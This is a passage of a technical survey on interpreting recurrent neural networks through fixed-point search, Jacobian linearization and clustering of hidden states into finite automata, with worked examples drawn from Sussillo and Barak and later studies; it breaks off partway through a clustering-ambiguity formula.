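# Fixed-point analysis and clustering of visited states in recurrent neural networks

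## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems with input

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. These networks classify sentences and forecast time series, and neuroscientists use them to model brain circuits. An early element can affect a later output only through the hidden state, so explaining a trained network largely means explaining how that vector changes. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, but it does not show how the network produces them.

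Fixed-point analysis and clustering are two common methods for analyzing recurrent networks. In fixed-point analysis, a researcher treats the network as a dynamical system, meaning a rule that turns the present state into the next one, and looks for fixed points, the states that the rule leaves unchanged. Most later work follows the form that Sussillo and Barak gave this method in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). In clustering, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the hidden states and groups those that lie close together. Both methods rely on the same few ideas from dynamical systems theory.

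### One map for each input

Write h(t) for the hidden state after step t and x(t) for the input at that step. The network's update is

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)),

where F is the update map. A simple tanh network has

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b).

The matrix W holds the weights between the units, U holds the weights from the input, and b is a constant offset for each unit. The function tanh squashes every component into the range from −1 to 1, so the hidden state never leaves a cube. Many models add a leak, as Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, do:

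h(t) = (1−α) h(t−1) + α tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b).

A small α makes the state change slowly, on a time scale of about 1/α steps. The LSTM and the GRU use gates to control how much of the old state carries over at each step. Their F is more complicated, but they fit the same general equation.

When the input is fixed at a value a, the update depends only on the hidden state and becomes the map F_a(h) = F(h, a). A network that reads symbols from an alphabet of M letters therefore has M maps, one for each letter, and the text determines the order in which they act. For example, the sequence a, b, b takes the starting state h(0) to F_b(F_b(F_a(h(0)))). Ashwin and Ceni (2023), in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, describe such a network as switching among M autonomous systems, which are systems whose rules do not change with time.

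The successive states h(0), h(1), h(2), … form a trajectory. The visited states are all the hidden states that a researcher records while the network processes a given set of inputs, and a different set of inputs generally gives different visited states. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) calls the visited states the state space that the network has learned, but "state space" ordinarily means every value the hidden state could take, visited or not.

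### Where a frozen input leads

A frozen input is one held constant, usually at zero. Under a frozen input, the network applies the same map at every step, so we can describe it with the standard terms of dynamical systems theory.

A fixed point is a state h* that the map sends to itself, h* = F_a(h*). A tanh network has at least one for every frozen input, because by Brouwer's theorem every continuous map from a cube into itself has a fixed point. An attractor is a set of states that the map carries into itself and to which all nearby states converge. Its basin is the set of all states that converge to it. The transient is the part of a trajectory before it settles on an attractor. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others, and the states that converge to a saddle often form the border between two basins.

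The simplest attractor is a single stable fixed point. A cycle is a loop of states that the network runs round indefinitely. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave whose frequency depends on a constant input, and for each of 51 input values the hidden state circled a fixed point that it never reached. A continuous attractor is a line or surface of fixed points. A state on it stays where it is, and nearby states off it move towards it. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found a close approximation to a line attractor in networks that judge whether a review is favourable. About 500 nearly fixed points lay along a curve, and the position of the state on that curve recorded the balance of praise and complaint so far. A chaotic attractor is a bounded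 set on which neighbouring trajectories drift apart and never repeat. According to *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2016), LSTM and GRU networks can have chaotic attractors even without input data.

Ashwin and Ceni give an example with most of these features, a two-unit leaky tanh network with α = 1/4. The units are not connected to each other, but each feeds back on itself, the first with weight 1/2 and the second with weight 7/4. There are two possible inputs. Under the input (1/4, 1/20), the map has two attracting fixed points with a saddle between them. The first unit has the same value at both attractors, while the second is about 0.93 at one and −0.91 at the other. At the saddle, the second unit is about −0.07, and a horizontal line through this point separates the basins. Under the input (−1/4, −1/2), the map has only one attractor, where both units are negative.

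Suppose the state is at the upper attractor when the second input arrives. The upper attractor no longer exists, and the state begins to fall, but after ten steps the second unit has dropped only to about 0.70. If the first input returns then, the state is still in the upper basin and climbs back to 0.93. According to Ashwin and Ceni, the second input takes about 30 steps to move every state from the upper half to the lower half, after which neither input will bring a state back up. With the second input frozen, every state goes to the lower attractor, but this is of little use for predicting the network's behavior in a sequence where that input never lasts longer than ten steps.

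### Stability and the Jacobian

Whether a fixed point attracts depends on the fate of small displacements from it. Let δ(t) = h(t) − h* be the displacement at step t. To a first approximation

δ(t) = J δ(t−1),

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the update map with respect to the hidden state. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the next value of unit i per unit of change in the present value of unit j. For the tanh network J = D W, where D is a diagonal matrix with the entries 1 − (h*_i)², the slopes of tanh at the fixed point. With the leak it becomes (1−α) I + α D W, where I is the identity matrix.

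An eigenvector of J is a direction along which J only rescales a displacement, multiplying it by the eigenvalue λ at each step. After t steps the displacement has been multiplied by λ^t, so it shrinks if |λ| < 1 and grows if |λ| > 1. If |λ| is exactly 1, whether it grows or shrinks depends on the terms that the approximation drops. In discrete time, a fixed point is therefore stable if all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, and it is a saddle if some are below 1 and some above. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the state rotates about the fixed point as it approaches or leaves. Decay is slow when |λ| is just below 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues express this as a time constant of |1/log|λ||, which is about 9 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9 and about 100 for one of 0.99.

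Much of the literature, including Sussillo and Barak's paper, works in continuous time, where the equation gives the rate of change of the state, dh/dt = G(h, x). A fixed point is then a state where G is zero. A displacement along an eigenvector of the Jacobian of G, with eigenvalue μ, changes as e^(μt), so it shrinks when the real part of μ is negative. The fixed point is stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. An eigenvalue of 0.5 therefore means instability in continuous time, although in discrete time it means that the displacement shrinks. The leaky network connects the two conventions because its update is a step of length α along dh/dt = −h + tanh(Wh + Ux + b). The fixed points are the same, and the eigenvalues are related by λ = 1 + αμ. The two stability tests usually agree when α is small, but a large step can overshoot and make a fixed point unstable in discrete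 time even though it is stable in continuous time.

Putting the numbers of Ashwin and Ceni's first input into these formulas gives:

| Second unit at the fixed point | Discrete-time eigenvalues | Continuous-time eigenvalues | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.85 and 0.81 | −0.60 and −0.77 | attractor |
| −0.07 | 0.85 and 1.19 | −0.60 and 0.74 | saddle |
| −0.91 | 0.85 and 0.82 | −0.60 and −0.71 | attractor |

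Eigenvalues describe long-run behavior near the fixed point, but they do not guarantee that every step brings the state closer. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, examined the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that takes 50 internal steps on a single image. At the fixed points he located, the largest eigenvalue magnitude had a median of 0.15, so displacements eventually shrink quickly, but the largest factor by which one step can stretch a displacement had a median of 3.2. Contraction, which requires a map to bring any two states closer by at least a fixed factor at every step, is therefore a stronger condition than having a stable fixed point.

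### The finite automaton and the parity machine

A finite automaton has finitely many states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol. The parity machine, about the smallest interesting case, reads zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. It starts in the state "even". The symbol 0 leaves the state unchanged, and the symbol 1 switches it. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine moves to odd, odd, even and odd.

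The task is addition modulo 2, the smallest case of addition modulo N, which Ceni and colleagues give as an example of a computation in which a network must respond differently depending on its starting value. To do this task for sequences of any length, a recurrent network needs one region of hidden states for "even" and a separate one for "odd". The map for input 0 must keep each region within itself, most easily with an attractor in each. The map for input 1 must send each region into the other, so neither region can contain a fixed point of that map, since the point would have to lie in both. A tanh network still has a fixed point under input 1, but the state does not go there while the network counts. If the input stays at 1, the state alternates between the two regions, in the simplest case in a cycle of length two.

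A search for fixed points under input 0 would thus find the two states of the automaton, but under input 1 it would find a point that corresponds to neither.

### Two questions about one state

Fixed-point analysis looks for where the update rule would take the state if the input stayed constant, while clustering the visited states shows where the state has been under a given set of inputs. The results can differ because a changing input may move the state on before it has settled, so that it spends its time on transients, and because the chosen inputs may never bring it near some of the attractors. Attractors as defined above apply only to a fixed input, because changing the input changes the map, and the new map generally moves a state that the old one left in place. A network may therefore have different attractors for different frozen inputs. In Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network,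 for example, the fixed points did not exist without the constant input that went with them. A theory for varying input replaces fixed points with whole trajectories, and Ceni and colleagues use it to count how many stable responses a network has to a given input sequence. This is a harder problem, and practical searches for fixed points freeze the input.

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues' results show how much clustering and fixed-point analysis can differ. They trained small networks to sort spoken-style requests into seven intents, such as asking for the weather or rating a book. The hidden states at the ends of the sentences fell into seven compact groups. For a GRU with 16 units, the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises with the separation of the groups, was 0.77. The researchers chose the number of groups in advance, but the score indicates that seven fits well. With the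 input held at zero, a search for fixed points from more than 25,000 visited states found only three stable ones in a GRU of the same size and four in the corresponding plain network. Unless the search missed some attractors, several intents must share a basin, and their groups would merge if the network kept updating with zero input after the last word. In use, the network gives its answer at the last word and stops updating.

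In the Continuous Thought Machine, the gap appears within a single trajectory. The image stays fixed, but the network's memory of its own activity changes at every step and affects the state much as a changing input would. Hannagan froze this memory at each step and found a single attracting fixed point, whose location changed from step to step. Each update moves the state most of the way to the current fixed point, but the memory then changes and the fixed point moves. Over 128 images, the state's mean distance was 41.4 from the current step's fixed point and only 5.9 from the previous step's.

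## Finding fixed points and slow points, and linearizing around them

Freezing the input and running the network until its state stops moving is often enough to find a stable fixed point. Running the dynamics backwards in time finds a fixed point that repels in every direction. Neither procedure finds saddles, because almost every trajectory that comes near a saddle leaves it, whichever way time runs. Saddles are worth finding because one with a single unstable direction can draw in states from a large region and send them on to either of two attractors. Sussillo and Barak therefore replaced simulation with a search for states of zero or very low speed. This search can find fixed points of every kind.

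### The search

The method has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and record the visited states.
2. Freeze the input and pick some of the visited states at random as starting points.
3. From each starting point, adjust the state little by little so that its speed falls. The weights stay as they are.
4. Keep the end states whose speed is below a threshold, and drop duplicates.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining state. Its eigenvalues and eigenvectors show which displacements grow, shrink or rotate.

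With G(h, x) again standing for the rate of change of the state in continuous time, Sussillo and Barak minimize

q(h) = ½ |G(h, x)|².

This is half the squared speed, the same expression as the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. It is zero at the fixed points and positive everywhere else. (Their own symbol for the velocity is F, which would clash with the update map.) In discrete time, the step from one state to the next takes the place of the velocity, and q has the form that *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives:

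q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|².

For the leaky tanh network, F(h, x) − h equals αG(h, x), so the discrete q is α² times the continuous q. With α = 0.2, it is 25 times smaller at the same state, so a threshold on q chosen for one form has to be rescaled for the other.

The gradient of q is JᵀG, where J is the Jacobian of G. Sussillo and Barak minimized q with a general-purpose MATLAB routine, supplying the gradient and the matrix JᵀJ, which approximates the second derivatives of q. This approximation omits a term proportional to the velocity, so it is exact at a fixed point.

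This matrix also explains why the search can find saddles. For any displacement δ from a fixed point, the curvature of q along δ is δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|², which is never negative and is positive in every direction unless J has a zero eigenvalue. A fixed point is therefore normally a strict local minimum of q, whether the network's dynamics pull states towards it or push them away.

The function q usually has many local minima, and a single descent reaches only one of them. Sussillo and Barak therefore started descents from many states that the network had visited, which also kept the search near the regions the network uses. They called an endpoint a fixed point if q had fallen to about the minimizer's numerical tolerance, and a ghost if it was a minimum with a clearly larger q. To collect slow points in general, they stopped each descent as soon as q fell below a cutoff, so these points need not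 be minima of q.

### A saddle in two dimensions

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a system of two variables:

dh₁/dt = (1 − h₁²) h₂
dh₂/dt = h₁/2 − h₂

The second rate is zero only where h₂ = h₁/2, and the first only where h₂ = 0 or h₁ = ±1. Both conditions hold at three points: (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian is

J = [ −2h₁h₂, 1 − h₁² ; ½, −1 ],

with a semicolon between the rows. At (1, ½) and at (−1, −½) it becomes [ −1, 0 ; ½, −1 ]. Both eigenvalues are −1, so these two points are attractors. At the origin it is [ 0, 1 ; ½, −1 ], and the eigenvalues solve μ² + μ − ½ = 0. They are (−1 ± √3)/2, or about 0.37 and −1.37, which makes the origin a saddle.

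The eigenvectors at the origin have the form (1, μ). A displacement along (1, 0.37) grows as e^(0.37t), and one along (1, −1.37) shrinks as e^(−1.37t). The states that converge to the saddle lie on a curve that passes through the origin in the direction (1, −1.37). Near the origin, states on one side of this curve go to (1, ½) and those on the other go to (−1, −½).

Gradient descent on q and simulation can lead from the same state to different fixed points. At (0.2, 0.1), the velocity is (0.096, 0), so q is about 0.0046. In simulation, the system moves away from the origin and eventually to (1, ½). Gradient descent on q ends at the origin, because a ridge in q separates the starting state from the attractor. Sussillo and Barak likewise started several descents from trajectories that pass close to the saddle, and two of the descents reached the saddle.

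### When a linear model is good enough

The linear model comes from a Taylor expansion. For a displacement δ from a state h*,

G(h* + δ) = G(h*) + Jδ + ½ δᵀG″δ + …,

where G″ stands for the second derivatives. The linear term describes the motion well if it is larger than the constant term before it and the quadratic term after it. Sussillo and Barak therefore require

|Jδ| > |G(h*)| and |Jδ| > |½ δᵀG″δ|.

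At a fixed point the constant term is zero, so unless Jδ is also zero, the constant-term inequality holds at any distance and the quadratic-term inequality holds once δ is small enough. If h* is not a fixed point, the constant-term inequality fails when δ is very small because the constant term is larger than Jδ, and the quadratic-term inequality fails when δ is large because the quadratic term is larger than Jδ. Both inequalities may still hold over a range of intermediate distances.

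To see how slow the point must be, suppose that J multiplies the length of δ by s and that the quadratic term has size ½c|δ|². The inequalities then hold for

|G(h*)|/s < |δ| < 2s/c.

This range is empty unless |G(h*)| is below 2s²/c, so the state must move slowly enough given the strength of the linear term and the curvature of the dynamics. Minimizing q lowers |G(h*)| but does not constrain the curvature, so Sussillo and Barak mention that a more elaborate function built on both inequalities might work better.

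Near a slow point h_s, the linear model keeps the constant term:

dδ/dt = Jδ + G(h_s).

Sussillo and Barak found that they could neglect this constant in practice. Whether that is safe depends on how long the task lasts. The speed at a state is √(2q), so a state that kept this speed for a time T would travel √(2q)·T. Over 30 units of time, that is about 0.42 for q = 10⁻⁴ and about 0.0004 for q = 10⁻¹⁰.

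Researchers linearized trained networks before this search was developed. Rodriguez and Wiles (1997), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, took the Jacobian at the fixed points for each input symbol separately. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, also used dynamical systems theory to explain a counting network.

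### A ghost

Another of Sussillo and Barak's two-variable systems contains an adjustable number a:

dh₁/dt = h₂ − (h₁² + ¼ + a)
dh₂/dt = h₁ − h₂

When a is negative, the system has two fixed points, a stable one at h₁ = h₂ = ½ + √(−a) and a saddle at h₁ = h₂ = ½ − √(−a). They merge at (½, ½) when a reaches zero. When a is positive there are no fixed points, but q still has a minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), known as the ghost of the two lost fixed points. The velocity there is −(a/2)(1, 1), and q is a²/4.

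The Jacobian at the ghost is [ −1, 1 ; 1, −1 ]. Its eigenvalues are 0, with eigenvector (1, 1), and −2, with eigenvector (1, −1). (The preprint gives the nonzero eigenvalue as −√2, but the eigenvalues must sum to the trace, which is −2.) Displacements along (1, −1) therefore shrink as e^(−2t), and nearby trajectories converge onto a common path, along which the state drifts slowly past the ghost. For small a, the drift and the quadratic term together give a passage time of about 2π/√a. With a = 0.01, the passage takes about 63 time units, whereas displacements across the path decay on a time scale of half a unit. A system can thus stay nearly still for a long time without any fixed point, and such delays are one possible source of clusters among the visited states.

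A ghost is a minimum of q, so the gradient JᵀG is zero there. Because the velocity G is not zero, J must have at least one zero eigenvalue. For a displacement δ along the corresponding eigenvector, Jδ is zero and cannot exceed the constant term, so the inequalities fail in that direction. The linear model still shows which displacements die out and how fast, but how long a state stays near the ghost depends on the constant and quadratic terms.

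### Eight memories and the saddles between them

Sussillo and Barak then trained three networks on simple tasks. In all of them, apart from constant offsets and a feedback loop from the output in one case, the state follows

dh/dt = −h + W tanh(h) + U x.

The Jacobian is −I + WD, where D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes 1 − tanh²(h_j).

One network, with 1,000 units, had to act as a 3-bit flip-flop, which stores three binary values. Each of its three inputs is mostly zero, with an occasional brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs must take the sign of the latest pulse on the matching input and hold it, regardless of the other two inputs. Between pulses, the network must store one of 2³ = 8 combinations. Sussillo and Barak drove it through all the transitions between these memories and drew 600 states at random from the trajectories. They searched for fixed points and slow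 points from these states with the input frozen at zero, because the network has to hold its memory under that condition.

The search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen are saddles, each with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. When Sussillo and Barak started the network just off such a saddle, along the unstable direction, it converged to one of the memories. If the eight memories are the corners of a cube, its 12 edges connect the pairs that differ in a single bit, which is fewer than the 16 saddles. Sussillo and Barak point out that two attractors can have more than one saddle between them, unlike in networks designed by hand to store eight patterns. The other two fixed points have four unstable directions each. Trajectories leaving them seem to connect three memories, but Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for them.

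Sussillo and Barak tested whether a saddle between two attractors plays a part in how the network switches between them. For the transition from the memory (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), they varied the size of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to the saddle, until the state crossed over to the new memory. The saddle therefore marks how far a pulse has to push the state. This experiment covers only one of the 24 one-bit transitions, but it is better evidence than the eigenvalues alone because it changes the input and observes how the network responds.

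### Oscillations far from their fixed points

The sine-wave network is a harder test of linearization because its state circles a fixed point without coming near it. The network's 51 target frequencies lie between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per unit of time. Sussillo and Barak held each of the 51 inputs constant and searched for fixed points. For 47 inputs, they found only one, in the middle of the oscillation. For the four slowest oscillations, they also found a second fixed point outside the loop, which they set aside because the central one matched the pattern of the other 47.

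Each of the 51 central points has 198 stable directions and two unstable ones, whose eigenvalues form a complex pair, σ ± iω. In the plane of the unstable directions, a displacement rotates at ω radians per unit of time and grows as e^(σt). For all 51 inputs, ω agreed closely with the target frequency. Sussillo and Barak computed the eigenvalues from the weights and the fixed points, without using the target frequencies, so the agreement is good evidence that the linear dynamics explain the rotation.

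They also checked why a linear model works so far from the point where they computed it. Along each of the 51 trajectories, the linear term of the expansion was at least twice as large as the quadratic term. The model still cannot explain the wave's amplitude. In the linear model, a positive σ means growth without limit, so the flattening of tanh at large values must keep the oscillation at a steady size.

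### A plane of slow points

The moving-average network has 100 units. It receives one-second pulses with values between −1 and 1, separated by gaps of 5 to 30 seconds. A separate input signals when a pulse is present. After each pulse, the network must output the average of the last two pulse values, so it has to remember two continuous values. A designer might store them in a plane attractor, a continuous attractor with one coordinate for each value.

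Training produced an approximate version. With the input held at zero, the states with q of at most 10⁻⁴ formed a two-dimensional surface. At each of these states, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other 98 corresponded to fast-decaying directions. A displacement along the surface therefore barely changes, while one off the surface soon decays. The nearly fixed points of the sentiment networks form a line, the one-dimensional counterpart of this surface.

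Sussillo and Barak found only two points on the surface with much smaller values of q, around 10⁻²¹. One attracts along both directions of the surface, and the second attracts along one direction and repels along the other. They treated these as fixed points but acknowledged that both might be ghosts, which would make no practical difference at such low speeds. In simulations of 1,000 seconds, the state drifted across the surface in a pattern shaped by these two points. A trial lasts only about 30 seconds, so this drift hardly affects the output. A search that accepted only exact fixed points would have returned these two points and missed the surface that stores the values.

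Sussillo and Barak tested whether the linear models explain the computation by replacing the network with them. They collected 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. A stricter cutoff would have made each linear model more accurate but covered the surface less well. At every time step, the replacement applied the linear model of the slow point closest to the current state. The full network processed the one-second pulse, and then the network and its replacement each ran for 20 seconds from the same state.

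During a transition, the value of the new pulse has to become the "last" value, and the old "last" value has to become the one before it. The mean squared difference between the network and the linear models that replaced it was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for shifting the old one. These are typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, on pulses that range from −1 to 1. The linear models therefore reproduce the storage well but the shift only roughly. They were not tested on the response to the pulse itself, which the full network handled.

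In the last experiment, Sussillo and Barak damaged the network by adding random Gaussian noise to the recurrent weights. They used standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 and made 50 damaged networks at each level. At a standard deviation of 0.006, the output drifted noticeably between pulses, but the mean squared error was still below 0.01 on average. In a network with this much noise, the search found the surface of slow points in about the same place as before, but all the slow points had higher values of q, and one fixed point lay away from the surface.

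This result supports the case for slow points. A trained network needs to hold a value only for as long as the task requires, so training won't necessarily produce exact fixed points if slow ones are good enough. With noise, it may also be impossible to tell a very slow point from a fixed one. But Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks, and left open whether the method would help with tasks that need more dimensions.

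### Software and present practice

Golub and Sussillo implemented the search in a TensorFlow toolbox, *FixedPointFinder* (2018). More recent libraries offer similar functions, including rnntoolkit, which works with PyTorch networks. It draws starting states at random from recorded trajectories and can add Gaussian noise to them to search beyond the states the network has visited. By default, it allows 5,000 iterations, sets a tolerance of 10⁻¹² on q and treats results within a distance of 10⁻³ of each other as the same point. On a surface of slow points, the number of points reported depends on that distance and the number of starting states, so the count is not meaningful by itself.

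Another library, BrainPy, discards points whose squared speed is above 10⁻⁵ by default. This cutoff allows speeds more than 2,000 times as high as rnntoolkit's default tolerance allows. BrainPy also has a filter that removes every point whose nearest neighbour is too far away. This filter removes failed searches, but it can also delete a genuine saddle that only one descent has reached.

Arithmetic precision limits how strict a tolerance can usefully be. Sussillo and Barak set the minimizer's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for the flip-flop and sine-wave networks. rnntoolkit defaults to 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors for numbers near 1 are somewhat below 10⁻⁷, so in a network of 100 units, values of q below roughly 10⁻¹³ reflect rounding more than movement.

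Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still take most of their starting states from the network's normal activity, but the number of states varies widely. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used the more than 25,000 states from their test sentences and counted very slow points as fixed points. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a search from only six states for each of two rhythms: the average activity during the rhythm and five slightly perturbed copies of it. The search accepted points with a squared speed below 10⁻¹⁰ when the input and noise were switched off. The average is a sensible starting point because the average of an oscillation lies inside its loop, where Sussillo and Barak found the fixed points of their sine-wave network. However, six starting points so close together can easily miss a fixed point elsewhere.

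The threshold can also vary within a single paper. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) fitted recurrent networks to recorded activity and then searched the fitted networks for fixed points. They used a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ for activity from a simulated network that had learned a memory task, and 10⁻⁹ for recordings of 117 neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. The looser threshold seems harmless for the recordings, because trials lasted 150 time steps and a state that only just met the threshold would move less than 0.01 in that time if its speed stayed the same. The stable fixed points formed groups according to the direction in which the monkey reached, and the neural trajectories ended at them.

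Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025), in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, selected slow points by rank instead of by a fixed threshold. They trained networks on working-memory tasks while pulling the connections towards patterns derived from the brain scans of people with and without schizophrenia. For each of the two delays in a task, they minimized q from 1,000 states and kept the 100 results with the lowest q. The cutoffs averaged about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Networks whose pattern had a wider range, that is, a larger contrast between sensory and association areas, had slow points with lower q and smaller maximum eigenvalues.

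A ranking always returns 100 points, however fast they move. Here the cutoff was lower in the networks with a wider range, so the eigenvalues that Abulikemu and colleagues compared came from points of different speeds. This does not affect the finding about q, because they averaged q over all points before selecting any.

A threshold relative to the network's ordinary speed avoids some of these difficulties. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) started its search from 1,000 random states of normal behavior and counted a result as a fixed point only if its speed was orders of magnitude below the speeds the network reached during that behavior. This rule carries over between networks with different numbers of units or different step sizes, where the same value of q can mean very different things. It still has to be checked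 against the task's duration, since even a very slow drift adds up when the network has to hold a value for a long time.

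## Clustering the visited states and reading an automaton from the clusters

Clustering requires only a record of the hidden states and the symbols that the network read between them, whereas a search for fixed points requires the network's update map and usually its derivatives. When the task is to recognize strings or predict the next symbol, a researcher can then treat each cluster as a state and count the transitions between clusters to build a finite automaton that a person can follow by hand.

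Reading an automaton from the clusters works only if the hidden states in each cluster are equivalent for the task. Two hidden states are equivalent if the network would give the same outputs from both, whatever symbols came next. Clustering algorithms group states by distance or density rather than by equivalence, so they rely on equivalent states lying close together. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) call this assumption the clustering hypothesis in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*.

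### From hidden states to an automaton

Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks*, divides extraction into phases that most methods share, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) gives much the same list. In full, the procedure is:

1. Run the trained network on sample strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
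2. Partition the recorded states into clusters.
3. For each cluster and each symbol, count how often the next hidden state falls in each cluster.
4. Where the same cluster and symbol lead to several clusters, keep the most frequent destination or split the cluster.
5. Label each cluster with the network's output there, and merge clusters that no further input can tell apart.

Suppose a network has learned the parity task, and its hidden states form four tight groups because the last symbol leaves a trace in the state as well:

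| Group | Number of ones so far | Last symbol | Next group on 0 | Next group on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | even | 0 | A | D |
| B | even | 1 | A | D |
| C | odd | 0 | C | B |
| D | odd | 1 | C | B |

Groups A and B have the same output and the same successors, as do C and D, so step 5 merges each pair and leaves the two-state parity machine. An algorithm limited to two clusters could instead group A with C and B with D, if changing the last symbol moves the hidden state further than changing the parity does. The transitions would still be deterministic, since the current cluster and the symbol determine the next cluster. But the machine would track only the last symbol, and each cluster would contain both even and odd states. A good partition must therefore separate states with different outputs as well as make the transitions deterministic.

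Keeping only the most frequent destination for each cluster and symbol always yields a deterministic automaton, but it discards the exceptions. If 950 of the 1,000 hidden states in a cluster move to one cluster on the symbol 0 and 50 move to another, the automaton records only the first transition. If each step had an independent 5% chance of such a mismatch, the automaton would match the network through 20 symbols only about 36% of the time.

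Conflicts arise when the researcher samples many strings. The alternative, a breadth-first search, starts from the initial hidden state, tries every symbol and continues only from clusters it has not reached before. Marzouk points out that this search produces no conflicts. The first hidden state to reach a cluster stands for all of its members, so the search never tests whether another member would have led to a different cluster.

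### Ways to partition the hidden states

Researchers in this field first used clustering to examine hidden states. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained a network to predict the next symbol in strings from a finite-state grammar. Cluster analyses showed that the hidden states encoded information about the path through the grammar that was relevant to the prediction. *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) reported that such a network can become a perfect recognizer for the grammar.

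Giles and colleagues (1992) turned the observation into an extraction method by dividing the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into a grid of boxes. With two intervals per unit, the state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls in the box (1, 0, 0). The drawback is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of units. A network of 50 units has 2⁵⁰ boxes, about 10¹⁵, although a breadth-first search needs to store only the ones it reaches.

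Even a two-interval grid can produce too many states. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied one to GRU networks trained on languages whose smallest automaton has five states. No search finished within the 50-second limit, by which point each had produced between 706 and 4,558 states. One of the unfinished automata, from a network with 50 units, covered about half of the test strings of length 10 and under 3% of those of length 50. The paper's own method starts from a coarse partition and refines it when the network and the extracted automaton classify a string differently.

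Other researchers fit the partition to the recorded states. *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences in a long short term memory (LSTM) architecture* (2019) lists k-means, hierarchical clustering and self-organizing maps among the methods in use. The algorithms differ in the clusters they can find and in what the researcher has to set:

| Method | The researcher sets | Shape of a cluster | Number of clusters |
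|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | intervals per unit | a box | the number of boxes reached |
| k-means | the number k | all points nearer to one mean than to any other, so the borders are flat | exactly k |
| DBSCAN | a radius and a minimum number of neighbours | any connected dense region | follows from the data; a smaller radius usually gives more |
| OPTICS | a minimum number of neighbours | any dense region, with less dependence on one radius | follows from the data |
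| Mean shift | a bandwidth, the width over which it averages | the points that climb to the same peak of density | the number of peaks; a smaller bandwidth gives more |

If equivalent states form a long curve, k-means will cut it into pieces, which step 5 can merge. DBSCAN can follow the curve, but it will also join two automaton states if a dense band of points connects them. The minimization step cannot separate them, so too many clusters are usually safer than too few. Marzouk gives this as the general rule for k-means.

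The clusters also depend on how distance is measured. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, clustered the states of gated networks with k-means and also tried a variant that records each state's position in an extra coordinate, with a separate coordinate for each string. They reasoned that states close in time should also be close in space. For two states at position 10 in different strings, the extra coordinates alone contribute a distance of √200, or about 14, while the hidden states of a ten-unit tanh network can be at most about 6.3 apart. Unless the researcher rescales the extra coordinates, they soon outweigh the hidden state and separate equivalent states merely because they come from different strings.

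*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a case that needs no clustering algorithm. It treats the hidden vector after each input sequence as a separate state, and if enough of these vectors overlap, all transitions eventually lead to states already found. Most networks do not produce such exact overlaps. According to *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), methods that learn an automaton passively, from recorded data, still rely on the clustering hypothesis.

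### Testing the hypothesis on known automata

Muškardin and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tasks where they knew the right answer. They took 59 regular languages, the languages that a finite automaton can recognize. Five came from earlier research, and the rest came from randomly generated automata with up to 12 states. Some of these automata give one of several outputs instead of accepting or rejecting. For each language they trained 24 networks, two at each of three sizes for each of four architectures (tanh, ReLU, LSTM and GRU). They analyzed only the 1,350 of the 1,416 networks that classified at least 80% of the test strings correctly.

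The researchers then ran each network and the smallest correct automaton side by side on 2,000 strings. This gave about 10,000 hidden states, each with the automaton state that belongs to it. The clustering algorithms saw only the hidden states. To score a cluster k, Muškardin and colleagues computed its ambiguity,

amb(k) = −Σ_q (n_qk / n_k) log_|Q| (n_qk / n_k).

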